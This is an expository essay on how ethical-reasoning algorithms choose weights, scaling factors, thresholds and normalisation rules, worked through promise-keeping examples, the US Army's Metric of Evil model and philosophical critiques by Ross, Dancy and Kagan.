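# Choosing weights and thresholds in ethical-reasoning algorithms

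## How a moral rule becomes a formula with numbers in it

Machine ethics is a field of research that tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. Its researchers build moral reasoners, programs that take a description of a choice and return a verdict on which option is morally better, permitted or required. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) describes one that advises on cases in which a patient refuses treatment, and another that works out when to remind an elderly patient to take her medication. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) describes a third, funded by the US Army, that compares military plans by the harm they would do.

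Ethical-reasoning algorithms often score each option on several moral considerations, multiply the scores by fixed numbers and add up the results. A parameter is any number in the formula that someone sets before a case comes in. The parameters often determine the verdict, and critics object that designers make them up.

### Ross's list of duties

A designer who wants several considerations in the formula needs a list of them, and a number of projects have started from a list by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued that several duties apply to us at once. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. He rejected both Kant's view that duties such as keeping promises have no exceptions and the view that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. He listed seven duties: keeping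 promises (fidelity), making up for one's wrongs (reparation), returning services (gratitude), distributing happiness according to merit (justice), improving the condition of others (beneficence), improving oneself, and not injuring others (non-maleficence).

Ross gives the example of a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He should break it, but the duty to keep it remains, so he will feel some compunction and ought to make it up to the friend somehow. More generally, Ross held that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. A programmer can easily read that as a sum, but Ross saw no general rules for how much each duty counts.

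Anderson and Anderson adopted his approach because it accounts for both consequences and rights, and because a designer can tailor the list of duties to a field such as medicine. They think its major drawback is that it needs a further principle for cases where the duties conflict. A weighted sum is one way to supply that principle.

### A promise and a stranger

In a small variant of Ross's case, Ana has promised to meet a friend at noon. On the way she finds a stranger with a sprained ankle, who will spend six hours in pain unless she drives him to a clinic. If she drives him, she misses her friend. The moral reasoner has two options to compare and two duties on its list, fidelity and beneficence.

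The designer has to turn the words and hours in the description into scores for the formula. Suppose she decides that keeping an ordinary promise scores 2 on fidelity. For beneficence she counts half a point for every hour of pain relieved, so driving the stranger scores 3. That half point is a scaling factor, a parameter that sets how an amount of harm, or a degree of intention or violation, turns into a score. For simplicity, an option that does nothing for a duty scores 0 on it, though many programs would give a negative score for violating one.

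Next come the weights. A weight is the number by which the program multiplies a consideration's score before it combines the scores. Let fidelity have a weight of 5 and beneficence a weight of 3. The value of an option *a* is then

V(a) = w₁ × s₁(a) + w₂ × s₂(a) + … + wₙ × sₙ(a)

where s₁(a) is the option's score on the first consideration, w₁ is the weight of that consideration, and so on down the list. The option with the highest total wins.

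| Option | Fidelity (weight 5) | Beneficence (weight 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the friend | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 10 |
| Drive the stranger | 5 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 |

Keeping the promise scores one point higher than driving the stranger, so Ana should keep it. If the weight of beneficence rises from 3 to 4, driving the stranger scores 12 and the verdict flips, although nothing about Ana, her friend or the ankle has changed. The two options tie at a weight of about 3.33.

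Changing the scaling factor can also flip the verdict. With the weight back at 3, counting each hour of pain as 0.6 of a point instead of 0.5 gives the stranger 10.8, which is enough to win. A designer who leaves the weights out is still choosing them, because this is the same as setting them all to 1, and the stranger then wins by 3 to 2. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a philosophical critique of the Andersons' work, describes their eldercare robot as adding up scores without weights. Early on, when a missed pill does no harm yet, reminding the patient totals −1 and leaving her alone totals 2, so the robot does not remind her.

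A threshold is a value at which the verdict changes. In the bare formula any lead is enough, so the threshold is a lead of zero. A designer who takes promises more seriously might require a lead of at least three points to justify breaking one. Then, even with beneficence at 4, the stranger's lead of two points is too small, and Ana must meet her friend. Ross similarly thought that a promise should not be broken just because keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Only a "much greater disparity" would justify that. Ross could leave the size of the disparity open, but the designer of a program has to set it as a number.

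Working systems have this structure. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes a program built on Ross's duties that computes the weighted sum of duty satisfaction for each action and counts the action with the greatest sum as right. The military model that Reed and Jones describe also computes a weighted sum, over twenty-seven kinds of consequence, but it adds up evil, so a lower total is better.

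A weighted sum makes a moral assumption that enough of one consideration can always make up for a shortfall in another. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) points out that a principle which must hold whatever else is at stake might need an infinite weight. Other designs postpone adding the considerations together. For example, the planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lists a plan's value on each consideration separately, so it needs a further rule to compare the lists.

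### Who supplies the numbers

So far Ana's designer has picked every number herself. She could instead use calibration, which means asking an ethicist for verdicts on particular cases and adjusting the parameters until the program's verdicts match them as closely as possible. Suppose the ethicist says that Ana should drive the stranger if the stranger faces six hours of pain, but should keep her promise if the stranger faces only four. With fidelity at 5, the scaling factor at 0.5 and the threshold back at zero, the six-hour verdict requires a beneficence weight above 3.33, and the four-hour verdict requires one below 5. The original weight of 3 is therefore too low, but a weight of 4 produces both verdicts.

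*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) sorts moral reasoners by where their moral content comes from. In a hand-written system, programmers encode all of it. Anyone can read and dispute such a system, but its designers have to foresee every factor that might matter. A learned system gets its content from examples. A prominent one is Delphi, a neural network trained on ethical judgements in ordinary language. Such a network also contains a very large number of "weights", but no single one stands for fidelity or beneficence, so nobody can ask whether the weight of fidelity is too high. In a mixed system, people supply the considerations, and an algorithm works out their relative importance from cases with known answers. The Andersons' programs and the one that Alcaraz and colleagues propose are both mixed. The charge that someone made the numbers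 up applies most strongly to hand-written and mixed systems, because each number in them has a moral meaning that somebody can be asked to defend.

### Three complaints under one word

Designers themselves question how these numbers are chosen. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, works on agents that learn by trial and reward, and considers giving them thresholds for how well they must fulfil a duty. She argues that the programmer should not choose such ethically significant parameters arbitrarily, and that they should be normatively justifiable. She suggests that the agent learn them from the corrections of a "moral judge", a person or group with authority over it, but leaves open who is entitled to fill that role. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes setting the initial values as "critical and controversial",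 which applies to both the paper's own proposal and the Andersons' robot.

Alcaraz and colleagues state openly that they stipulated all the weights in their running example, in which you promised your mother you would eat a piece of cake that your hungry niece would like. They give the promise a weight of 2 and the niece's hunger a weight of 3, then add three further reasons and two facts that alter the force of the reasons. On their simplest formula, giving the cake away wins by 4 to 2. If they had set the niece's hunger below 1, eating it would have won. Stipulating weights is harmless in a toy case meant to illustrate definitions, but it would not be in a program that somebody relied on.

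"Arbitrary" covers at least three different complaints here, and a reply to one of them may leave the others untouched.

One complaint is that nobody gave a reason for the number. Ana's designer set fidelity at 5, though no argument or evidence favours 5 over 4 or 6. This complaint is about how the designer chose the number, so it can be fair even when the number happens to be a good one. Answering it takes a reason that favours the chosen value over its rivals. "Promises matter more than favours to strangers" supports giving fidelity the larger weight, but not choosing weights of 5 and 3 over 5 and 4, and those two pairs give opposite verdicts. Ross insisted that there is "nothing arbitrary" about the prima facie duties, since each rests on a definite circumstance, such as having made a promise, that plainly matters morally. A designer who borrows his list can use that defence for the duties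 but not for their weights, because Ross offered no numbers.

Another complaint is that the evidence fits many numbers equally well. Calibration gave Ana's designer a reason to prefer 4 to 3, but 3.5 and 4.9 match the ethicist's two verdicts just as well. If the ethicist adds that Ana should help when the stranger faces five hours of pain, the weight must lie between 4 and 5, but weights of 4.2 and 4.8 still give different verdicts when the stranger faces four and a half hours. A parameter is identified when one value fits the data better than any other, and Ana's weight is not identified. The designer can collect more verdicts close to the tipping point. Alternatively, she can show that the choice makes no practical difference because all the remaining values give the same verdict in every case the program is likely to handle.

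Some of this looseness never affects the verdict. Doubling both weights doubles both totals, so the same option still wins. The scaling factor for pain and the weight of beneficence enter Ana's formula only as a product, so their separate values can't be worked out from any collection of verdicts. This should concern only someone who wants to use the weight by itself as a measure of how much beneficence matters.

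Alcaraz and colleagues provide some evidence on how often the weights decide the answer. They generated random artificial cases with five options each, worked out the "correct" answers from hidden weights, and tried to recover those answers by giving every consideration the same weight. This got between 62 and 73 per cent of the cases right, depending on the formula, whereas weights that an algorithm had fitted to sample cases usually scored between 90 and 95 per cent. So in a majority of these cases it was enough to know which reasons were present and how they were connected. That figure may not hold in real use, because the cases people bring to a moral reasoner are more likely to be close calls than randomly generated cases are, and the weights matter more in close calls.

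The remaining objection is that there may be no moral fact that could make one number correct, in which case more data would not help. Ross took a middle position. He assumed that good comes in definite amounts, but denied that we can measure it exactly. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* is more optimistic, and compares the task to rating one's pain for a doctor on a scale from 1 to 10. Patients find the question confusing but usually settle on a number or a range. This shows that people can produce numbers when pressed, but not that the numbers correspond to anything. Patients also have a pain to rate, whereas people choosing moral weights may have nothing comparable.

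A full answer to this complaint would argue that the relevant moral quantities exist and have the structure the formula assumes. A more modest answer is that the number does not need a fact that makes it correct. No fact makes 18 rather than 17 the correct voting age, yet legislators can give good reasons for setting a minimum age and keeping it within a certain range. Even without a uniquely correct number, some numbers would still be worse than others. A beneficence weight of 0.01, for example, is too low whatever one thinks about moral facts, because it would require Ana to keep her appointment even if the stranger faced a month of pain.

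Some machine ethicists try to avoid the problem by limiting where machines may act. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) includes a defence of deriving a decision principle from cases where applied ethicists find the correct action clear, and a proposal that machines should not act autonomously where there is no consensus. Under that policy, the program would handle the six-hour stranger and the four-hour stranger, about whom the experts agree, and it could use any weight that gets both cases right. If the experts disagreed about the stranger who faces four and a half hours, a person would have to decide.

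## Scaling harms and duties into numbers

Ana's designer scored the stranger's pain at half a point per hour, so twelve hours counted as twice as bad as six. She could have given later hours fewer points, or added points if someone had caused the pain on purpose. A designer makes these choices before setting the weights, because they determine what the weights multiply.

### Counting evil

The Metric of Evil, the military model that Reed and Jones describe, has several scaling factors of this kind, and its formula and values are public. Gregory Tackett proposed it in 2009, and the US Army asked a team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville to turn the proposal into a working model. The team reported in 2010. It built prototype software but never declared the model suitable for practical use, so the model is now mainly of historical interest.

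"Evil" here means harm that the actor intends or could anticipate. It covers injuries to people, damage to infrastructure and breaches of laws and treaties, but not harm to animals or the environment. Tackett's version required analysts to grade each harm's severity and label it necessary, consequential, selfish or malicious. Reed and Jones worry that a biased analyst could, consciously or not, use such labels to excuse some harms and condemn others.

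The Huntsville team therefore replaced most of the grading with counting. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's project page for the model, *Metric of Evil*, describes the inputs as quantitative and objective as far as possible. They include counts of people killed, wounded and captured among friendly forces, enemy forces and non-combatants; civilians left homeless or unemployed; essential and cultural facilities destroyed; and treaty violations and broken national promises. Some grading remained because nobody defined where a minor treaty violation becomes a major one.

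Counting does not remove the moral judgements, because many of them move into the formula. The evil of a plan is

E = Σ (nᵢ^D × mᵢ^F × wᵢ)

where nᵢ is the count for a consequence, mᵢ is a number for how far the actor intended it, wᵢ is its weight, and the sum runs over all twenty-seven consequences. The user enters a high and a low estimate of each count, and the program merges the two resulting totals. The user also marks each consequence as intended, merely anticipated, or neither. The program turns that mark into a value of m, which the user cannot change. D and F are the same for every consequence.

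The designers called D the Diminishment Factor. Evil rises in proportion to the count when D is 1, but when D is below 1, each further harm adds less than the one before. At 0.5, for example, the formula takes the square root of the count, so one death scores 1, a hundred deaths score 10 and ten thousand score 100. The team published two sets of fitted values, with D at 0.85 in one and 0.5 in the other.

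When D is below 1, each further increase in harm adds less evil than the one before. With D at 0.5, the first hundred deaths add 10 points and the second hundred add only about 4. Reed and Jones at one point write that a value below 1 makes each increase in harm produce "a progressively larger increase" in evil, which is almost certainly a slip. Elsewhere the same article describes a diminishing margin, and it concludes that the occurrence of a harm matters much more than its amount, which also fits shrinking increments. *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, a later article by an overlapping team (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2016), reports the same finding about the early model.

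Reed and Jones also describe the effect of F, the Evil Power Factor, backwards. They write that a small F makes intention matter and a large F makes intended and merely anticipated harms similar. But in their formula, a larger F widens the ratio between the two, as long as both have positive values of m and the intended harm has the higher one. Suppose, using invented values, that an intended harm has an m of 1 and an anticipated one has an m of 0.5. The anticipated harm then counts almost as much as the intended one if F is close to 0, half as much if F is 1, and one eighth as much if F is 3, the published value. The later article again agrees with the formula, since it describes direct intent as decisive in the early model, as one would expect with an F of 3. A designer who followed the earlier description and lowered F to make intention matter more would make it matter less.

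### Reasons for D and F

The designers chose D, F and the weights to make the model's verdicts match those of human experts. They did not present the formula as a statement of moral principle. Agreement with experts is a reason for choosing these values, but it does not settle whether a D of 0.5 is morally defensible.

An exponent D of 0.5 is hard to defend as a claim about deaths, because the hundredth victim loses as much as the first. It also makes the total depend on how a planner divides up events. Two raids that each kill a hundred people score 10 each, for a total of 20, while one raid that kills two hundred scores 14.1. A planner could therefore cut the score by almost 30 per cent by describing the two raids as one operation, without saving any lives. If D is 1, the total is the same either way.

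Other harms may call for an exponent D above 1. Destroying a town's last hospital, for example, is probably worse than destroying the first of three. The formula applies the same D to deaths, hospitals and broken promises, so a designer who wanted to treat them differently would have to choose and justify a separate exponent for each.

A positive F is easier to defend, because many people think it worse to kill civilians deliberately than to kill them as a foreseen side effect. But the designer can't infer from that view whether a foreseen death should count half or an eighth as much as an intended one.

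### Seven hundred civilians or five thousand soldiers

A scenario that Reed and colleagues wrote for their later study shows how much these factors matter. Two countries, Green and Purple, are fighting over a border province. Purple troops have occupied a village and are holding its residents. Green has two ways to retake the village, both certain to work. A ground assault would cause about 700 civilian casualties and 65 military ones, and would destroy two cultural sites. An air strike on a Purple base across the border would cause 5,000 military casualties, mostly Purple, and damage or destroy ten historical landmarks and five utilities. It would harm no civilians, because Purple has evacuated the area.

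The calculation below is not from their article. It applies the Metric of Evil's formula to a simplified version of the case, with 700 civilian casualties on one side and 5,000 combatant casualties on the other. It ignores the buildings and the 65 soldiers, treats all combatants as one category and assumes the same degree of intention throughout. The two plans then tie when

weight of a civilian ÷ weight of a combatant = (5,000 ÷ 700)^D

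Above that ratio the air strike is the lesser evil, and below it the ground assault is.

| D | 700 civilians score | 5,000 combatants score | Verdict flips at a weight ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 5,000 | 7.1 |
| 0.85 | 262 | 1,394 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 70.7 | 2.7 |

A designer who gives civilians six times the weight of combatants would choose the ground assault if D is 1 and the air strike if D is 0.85, even though the weight she gives civilians is the same in both cases.

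The model's own weights can produce a near tie between the two plans. In the version with D at 0.85, a wounded non-combatant has a weight of 8 per cent and a wounded combatant 1.5 per cent, a ratio of 5.33. If all the casualties are wounded, the plans score 2,096 and 2,090. Raising D to 1 favours the ground assault, and lowering it to 0.5 favours the air strike. If all the casualties are deaths, the weights are 30 and 2 per cent, and the ratio of 15 favours the air strike at all three values of D.

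Intention can reverse even that result. Green would foresee the civilian casualties without intending them, but it might well intend the military ones. With the invented m values of 1 and 0.5 and the published F of 3, the civilians' score falls to an eighth of its previous value. At a D of 0.85, the tipping point rises from 5.3 to 42.5, so a weight ratio of 15 now selects the ground assault. If F were 1, the tipping point would be 10.6, and the same weights would select the air strike.

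One therefore can't interpret a statement such as "this program gives a civilian death fifteen times the weight of a combatant death" without knowing D, F and the values of m. Two programs can disagree about the village even when their weights are identical, and they don't need the same weights to agree about every case.

### When adding scores makes sense

Designers can count casualties, but they often grade breaches of trust and losses of autonomy because these don't come in countable units. The Andersons' medical program, for instance, scores each duty from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Whether such grades can be added depends on what kind of scale they form.

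An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner in second place may be a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is a convention. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as many" makes sense. A count of casualties is a ratio scale for the number of people hurt, but it may not be one for how bad their injuries are, taken together. Setting D to a value other than 1 means assuming that it is not.

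Grades from −2 to +2 are at first only ordinal. They rank a serious violation as worse than a minor one, but don't establish that it is exactly twice as bad. Suppose that one option seriously violates a single duty, while another commits minor violations of three duties, and all the duties have the same weight. The totals are −2 and −3, so the program selects the first option. If the designer had graded a serious violation −4, the totals would be −4 and −3, and the program would select the second option, even though the grades would still be in the same order. The original result depends on the assumption that the steps between grades are equal, and a designer who uses −2 because it is the next whole number after −1 makes that assumption without justifying it.

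In a survey by Reed and colleagues, participants could answer that a plan was "somewhat" or "clearly" ethically preferable. The researchers note that the second answer cannot be assumed to express twice the preference of the first, so they measured agreement with a statistic that suits ordinal data. A program that multiplies grades by weights and adds up the results has to assume how far apart the grades are.

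A weighted sum does not require a true zero, however. If a designer adds 10 points to every option's fidelity score, every total rises by the same amount and the ranking does not change. If the unit changes, the designer can adjust the weight to compensate, as in Ana's formula. Equal steps are therefore enough to compare options by a weighted sum. The Metric of Evil also requires a true zero, because it raises n and m to a power and multiplies them. Its n is a count, but its m comes from three ordered labels, so the formula treats an ordinal judgement about intention as if it were a measurement with a true zero.

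Adding also assumes that each consideration contributes the same amount whatever happens to the others. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA* (multi-criteria decision analysis), warn that an additive formula rules out interactions between criteria, and that criteria that are not truly independent are a serious trap. The Metric of Evil seems to have this problem. Its inputs include both the number of essential facilities destroyed and the number of civilians left without essential facilities. Bombing a waterworks can raise both counts, so the model may count much the same harm twice. Calibration might lower the two weights to compensate, but the model would then undercount the harm when civilians lose their water for some other reason.

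### Weights depend on the range

Decision analysts, who advise people on choices with several objectives, have long dealt with the link between weights and scales. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much gain on one objective compensates for achieving less on another. "Seven combatant casualties are as bad as one civilian casualty" states such a trade-off, but "civilians matter more than combatants" and "civilians have a weight of 2" do not.

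The difference matters when a program rescales its scores. A common method gives the worst available option a harm score of 1 on each consideration and the best a 0. In the simplified village case, the ground assault then scores 1 for civilian harm and 0 for combatant harm, and the air strike scores 0 and 1. The verdict now flips at a weight ratio of 1, where it previously flipped at 7.1 with D at 1. The moral trade-off at the tipping point is the same, because equal weights on the new scale make 700 civilian casualties as bad as 5,000 combatant ones, so each civilian still counts for 7.1 combatants.

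Suppose the designer sets the weights at 2 for civilians and 1 for combatants. The ground assault scores 2 and the air strike scores 1, so the program recommends the air strike. Each civilian counts for about 14 combatants. Then new intelligence reduces the expected civilian casualties from 700 to 70. The ground assault is still the worst option for civilians, so it still scores 1 on that consideration, and the program's recommendation doesn't change. But the air strike now means 5,000 combatant casualties to spare 70 civilians, and each civilian counts for about 143 combatants. To keep the original trade-off, the designer would have to cut the civilian weight from 2 to 0.2, and the program would then recommend the ground assault.

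Swing weighting takes the range of each consideration into account when eliciting weights. The analyst asks the expert to imagine an outcome that is as bad as possible on every consideration, in this case 700 civilian and 5,000 combatant casualties. The expert says which consideration she would most like to move from its worst level to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and she rates the others against it. If preventing the 5,000 combatant casualties seems half as valuable as preventing the 700 civilian ones, it gets 50 points, which gives weights of 2 and 1. When the civilian figure drops to 70, the analyst has to ask again, because the expert is now rating a smaller swing.

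In theory, a consideration's weight should grow with the range of outcomes at stake, but people do not reliably make this adjustment when the analyst simply asks how important each consideration is. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments that compared direct importance ratings with swing weights and with weights derived from trade-offs. The direct ratings did not change with the range. If a designer asks an ethicist to rate non-maleficence against fidelity "on a scale of 1 to 10", she is in the same position as those participants, and the formula may not be able to use her answer even if it is sincere and well considered.

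The Metric of Evil partly avoids this difficulty by counting people and buildings on fixed scales, so its weights do not have to change with the available options. A designer who uses fixed scales has to decide how much one unit of each harm counts relative to the others. In the version with D at 0.85, a broken national promise has a weight of 4 per cent and a dead soldier 2 per cent. With equal intention, breaking one promise then counts as being as evil as killing slightly more than two soldiers, a ratio few people would choose if asked directly.

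### Normalising the scales

When considerations have no common unit, a designer can use a general rule to put them on one scale. This is called normalisation. One rule divides each consideration's scores by their range, as in the village example. Another divides them by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average, which gives every consideration the same variance.

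Work on moral uncertainty has closely examined the choice of scaling rule. Someone unsure which moral theory is true might want to weigh each theory's verdicts by how likely the theory is, but the theories do not share a unit of value. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour equalising the theories' variance, on the ground that this gives each theory equal influence. This is the kind of reason needed to answer the charge of arbitrariness, since it supports one rule over its rivals before anyone has seen which verdicts follow.

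The two rules can disagree even in a small case. Suppose a clinic has four possible appointment schedules, and its program scores each from 0 to 10 for fairness and for benefit to patients and weights the two scores equally.

| Schedule | Fairness | Benefit | Total after dividing by range | Total after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.46 |
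| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the range selects schedule 1, and dividing by the standard deviation selects schedule 2. Benefit and fairness scores both have a range of 10. Half the schedules have the top fairness score and half have the bottom one, so fairness has a standard deviation of 5. Most of the benefit scores lie close together, so benefit has a standard deviation of only 4.06, and dividing by it makes a point of benefit count for more than a point of fairness.

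Options that ought not to matter also affect the results of both rules. Schedule 3 is no fairer than schedule 1 and does less good, so nobody has a reason to choose it. Yet if the clinic deletes it, the range of the benefit scores falls from 10 to 9, and schedules 1 and 2 tie under the range rule. Under the variance rule, if the clerk enters schedule 2 twice, the standard deviations change and schedule 1 wins by 2.26 to 2.18.

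When there are only two options, each favoured by a different consideration, neither rule reflects the size of the stakes. The gap between the options is always one range, or two standard deviations, whether the ground assault harms 700 civilians or 70. A designer can avoid this by normalising over a large fixed set of cases, such as all the decisions the program is likely to face. She then has to decide which cases belong in the set and how often each kind occurs, and a set made up mostly of medical emergencies will produce different scales from one made up mostly of routine appointments.

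The argument for equal influence is also weaker for duties than for theories. Someone torn between two theories has good reason not to let one dominate merely because its numbers are larger. But few people think gratitude should influence as many verdicts as the duty not to injure others. A designer can correct for that with unequal weights, in which case normalisation only sets the scale for those weights. If the considerations already share a unit, as casualties do, she has good reason not to normalise them, because doing so discards the information that 5,000 people are more than 700.

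## Weights and how much each consideration counts

Once a designer has chosen the scales, she has to decide how much each consideration counts. Ana's designer gave fidelity a weight of 5 because she thinks promises matter a great deal. In another program, a number in the same place in the formula may mean something different.

### Three meanings of a weight

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three ways of combining moral inputs. Value aggregation combines considerations such as privacy and fairness into an overall value for an option, and its weights express how important each consideration is. Uncertainty aggregation combines the valuations of rival moral theories, and its weights are probabilities. Social aggregation combines different people's preferences, so the relevant numbers are often the shares of people who hold each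 view.

Their running example is a program that decides whether a social media company should remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked child that documents the horrors of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program gives openness a weight of 0.6 and dignity a weight of 0.4. Leaving the photograph up scores 2 on openness and −4 on dignity, and removing it scores 0 on both. If the weights represent importance, leaving it up totals 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the program removes it. The sum is the same if the weights are the designer's confidence in two theories, one that values only openness and one that values only dignity. But if the weights are the shares of users who want to keep and to remove the photograph, and the program follows the majority, the photograph stays up.

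Importance weights and confidence weights give the same total here, but a designer would defend them differently. An argument that dignity matters more than she thought is a reason to raise the importance weight on dignity. An objection to the theory that values only openness is a reason to lower her confidence in that theory, even if the objection has nothing to do with photographs. The shares would change only if there were a new survey.

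Designers can easily confuse the share of people who favour a consideration with its importance. If every user thinks openness matters slightly more than dignity, a survey that asks which matters more will give openness 100 per cent. A designer who uses that figure as the weight for openness will give dignity no weight, even though every user considers it almost as important.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that a designer who lets the public decide, to avoid the charge of arbitrariness, only moves the moral choices elsewhere. Somebody has to decide whose views count, how to record them and how to combine them. They cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no procedure for combining views can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so the designer has to give one up. She also has to decide which questions to put to the public. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want his own phone to block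 nude images, and Baum and Slavkovik think a majority vote on that would violate his autonomy.

Ana's weights express importance, and the philosophical objections below concern weights of that kind.

### Ross on ranking the duties

Ross thought we could know what our prima facie duties are, but not which of them outweighs the others in a particular case. He counted a statement as certain only if it is self-evident or follows from self-evident premises. He took it to be self-evident that a promise creates some duty to keep it. But it is not self-evident that Ana should keep her promise today, because doing so is right in one respect and wrong in another. She also can't deduce it from the general principles that keeping promises tends to be right and leaving people in pain tends to be wrong, because no further principle settles whether the whole act is right. Ross compared this to judging a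 poem, where nobody deduces the overall beauty from the separate beauties and defects.

He offers some rough rankings. The duty not to injure people is more binding than the duty to help them, so we generally should not steal from one person to give alms to another. If keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, we should keep the promise. A designer can use these rankings to rule out some weights, but she can't use them to work out how much good the alms would have to do before the theft became right, if it ever would.

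Suppose Ana has instead promised to sit with her friend before a serious operation. Ross thinks helping should come before a promise only when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, so Ana should probably keep her promise despite the sprained ankle. With a beneficence weight of 4, the formula still favours going to the clinic by 12 to 10 if every promise scores 2. The designer can correct this without changing the weights by scoring the graver promise 6, but that moves the difficulty into the scores. Someone has to judge that this promise deserves a 6, and Ross found no principle for making that kind of judgement.

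Ross's argument is about what we can know or prove, so some weighting could still be correct, or a formula could match people's considered opinions quite well. He also points out that his rivals have the same problem, because a utilitarian choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure can only rely on an opinion about which is the greater good. If Ross is right, a designer can't derive her weights from the duties themselves, but she can still try to estimate them from opinions about cases.

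### Reasons that change with context

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons poses a deeper problem for fixed weights. Holists think a fact that favours an act in one situation may count for nothing in another, or even against the act. Atomists hold that a reason has the same direction and weight everywhere. The case against fixed weights is that they assume a consideration makes the same contribution, for a given score, wherever it is present, and in some cases it does not.

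Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a possible example from Derek Parfit. In outcome A, everyone is well off. Outcome A+ has the same people, just as well off, plus another group whose lives are worth living but less good. Parfit counts the inequality in A+ as a bad feature but denies that it makes A+ worse than A, because it arises only from adding people. Dancy asks how both claims can be true. One reading he considers is that inequality can be bad in itself without making an outcome worse in this comparison.

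A weighted sum cannot represent that distinction. It ranks outcomes by their totals, so any deduction for inequality lowers A+ relative to A. The deduction is the same if the inequality arose because a government impoverished half the population. If Parfit is right, the deduction should affect the ranking only in the second case.

An atomist can reply that the designer has described the consideration badly. Perhaps what matters is inequality that leaves somebody worse off than they would have been, and this kind of inequality has the same weight everywhere. That reply may well work for Parfit's case, but the designer then has to find the right description of every consideration on her list, and each description has to allow for exceptions that nobody has thought of yet.

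In some cases, a consideration seems to count in the opposite direction from usual. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but many people think a bully's enjoyment makes his bullying worse. Even Ross called pleasure good only when it is neither undeserved nor the expression of a bad disposition. A program that gives pleasure a fixed positive weight would count the bully's enjoyment in favour of his bullying.

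### Kagan on adding reasons together

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, questions the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions. He focuses on what he calls contrast arguments, which *The Significance of Value Additivity* describes as pervasive but controversial. In a contrast argument, a philosopher compares two cases that differ in a single factor. If the cases differ morally, she concludes that the factor matters; otherwise, that it doesn't. To apply that conclusion to other cases, she has to assume that the factor makes the same difference whatever else is present. Addition would guarantee this, but other ways of combining factors would not, so she needs an argument for addition.

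The difference between killing and letting die matters a great deal in some cases and apparently not at all in others. Pushing a bystander into a deep pit is much worse than failing to warn him about it. But if the man near the pit is trying to murder you, and you can survive only if he falls in, pushing him seems no worse than failing to warn him.

A formula that deducts ten points for killing makes the same deduction in both pairs. It could get both right if it multiplied the deduction by 1 for a bystander and by 0 for an attacker. The Metric of Evil already does something similar with its number for intention.

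Ana's designer used a contrast argument to calibrate her program. The ethicist gave verdicts on two strangers who differed only in that one faced four hours of pain and the other six, and the designer used the resulting weight for everyone Ana might meet. If Kagan is right, the designer may learn little from those verdicts about a stranger who sprained his ankle while trying to rob Ana, and she would have to ask the ethicist about him separately.

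*The Significance of Value Additivity* also cites G. E. Moore's warning against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. A football team of mediocre players who work well together may beat a team of brilliant individualists, and tasty ingredients may make a disgusting dish. The second example is a problem even for assumptions much weaker than additivity, such as Baum and Slavkovik's proposed minimal condition on combining values, which is that including one more morally positive value must raise the total. That condition is false if moral goods sometimes combine as the ingredients do.

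Designers have good practical reasons to start by adding up the weighted considerations. A sum is easy to compute and inspect, and it fits the common experience of being pulled in two directions by a hard choice. The objections to addition give designers reason to look for considerations that affect one another, and a formula can include some of these effects.

### Default weights and what alters them

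Alcaraz and colleagues build such effects into their model. Each reason favours or opposes an option and has a default weight, which is the same in every situation. Other facts can then change the weight it has in a particular case. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it and an undercutter removes it completely. On their additive function, the final weight of a reason is

f = u × max(0, w + sum of amplifiers − sum of attenuators)

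where w is the default weight, and u is 0 if an undercutter applies and 1 otherwise. These facts can have modifiers of their own, so the program starts with those that nothing else affects and works inwards.

In the cake example, the promise (weight 2) and your own pleasure (2) favour eating the cake, while your niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) favour giving it to her. She stole a toy earlier, which is a reason of weight 3 against rewarding her with cake. Her sincere regret attenuates that reason by 2, to a weight of 1. Your mother then notices the girl's hungry look and releases you from the promise, which undercuts the promise as a reason to eat the cake.

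| What has happened | Eat the cake | Give it away | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither regret nor release | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | Eat |
| Regret only | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Either |
| Release only | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | Either |
| Both | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Give |

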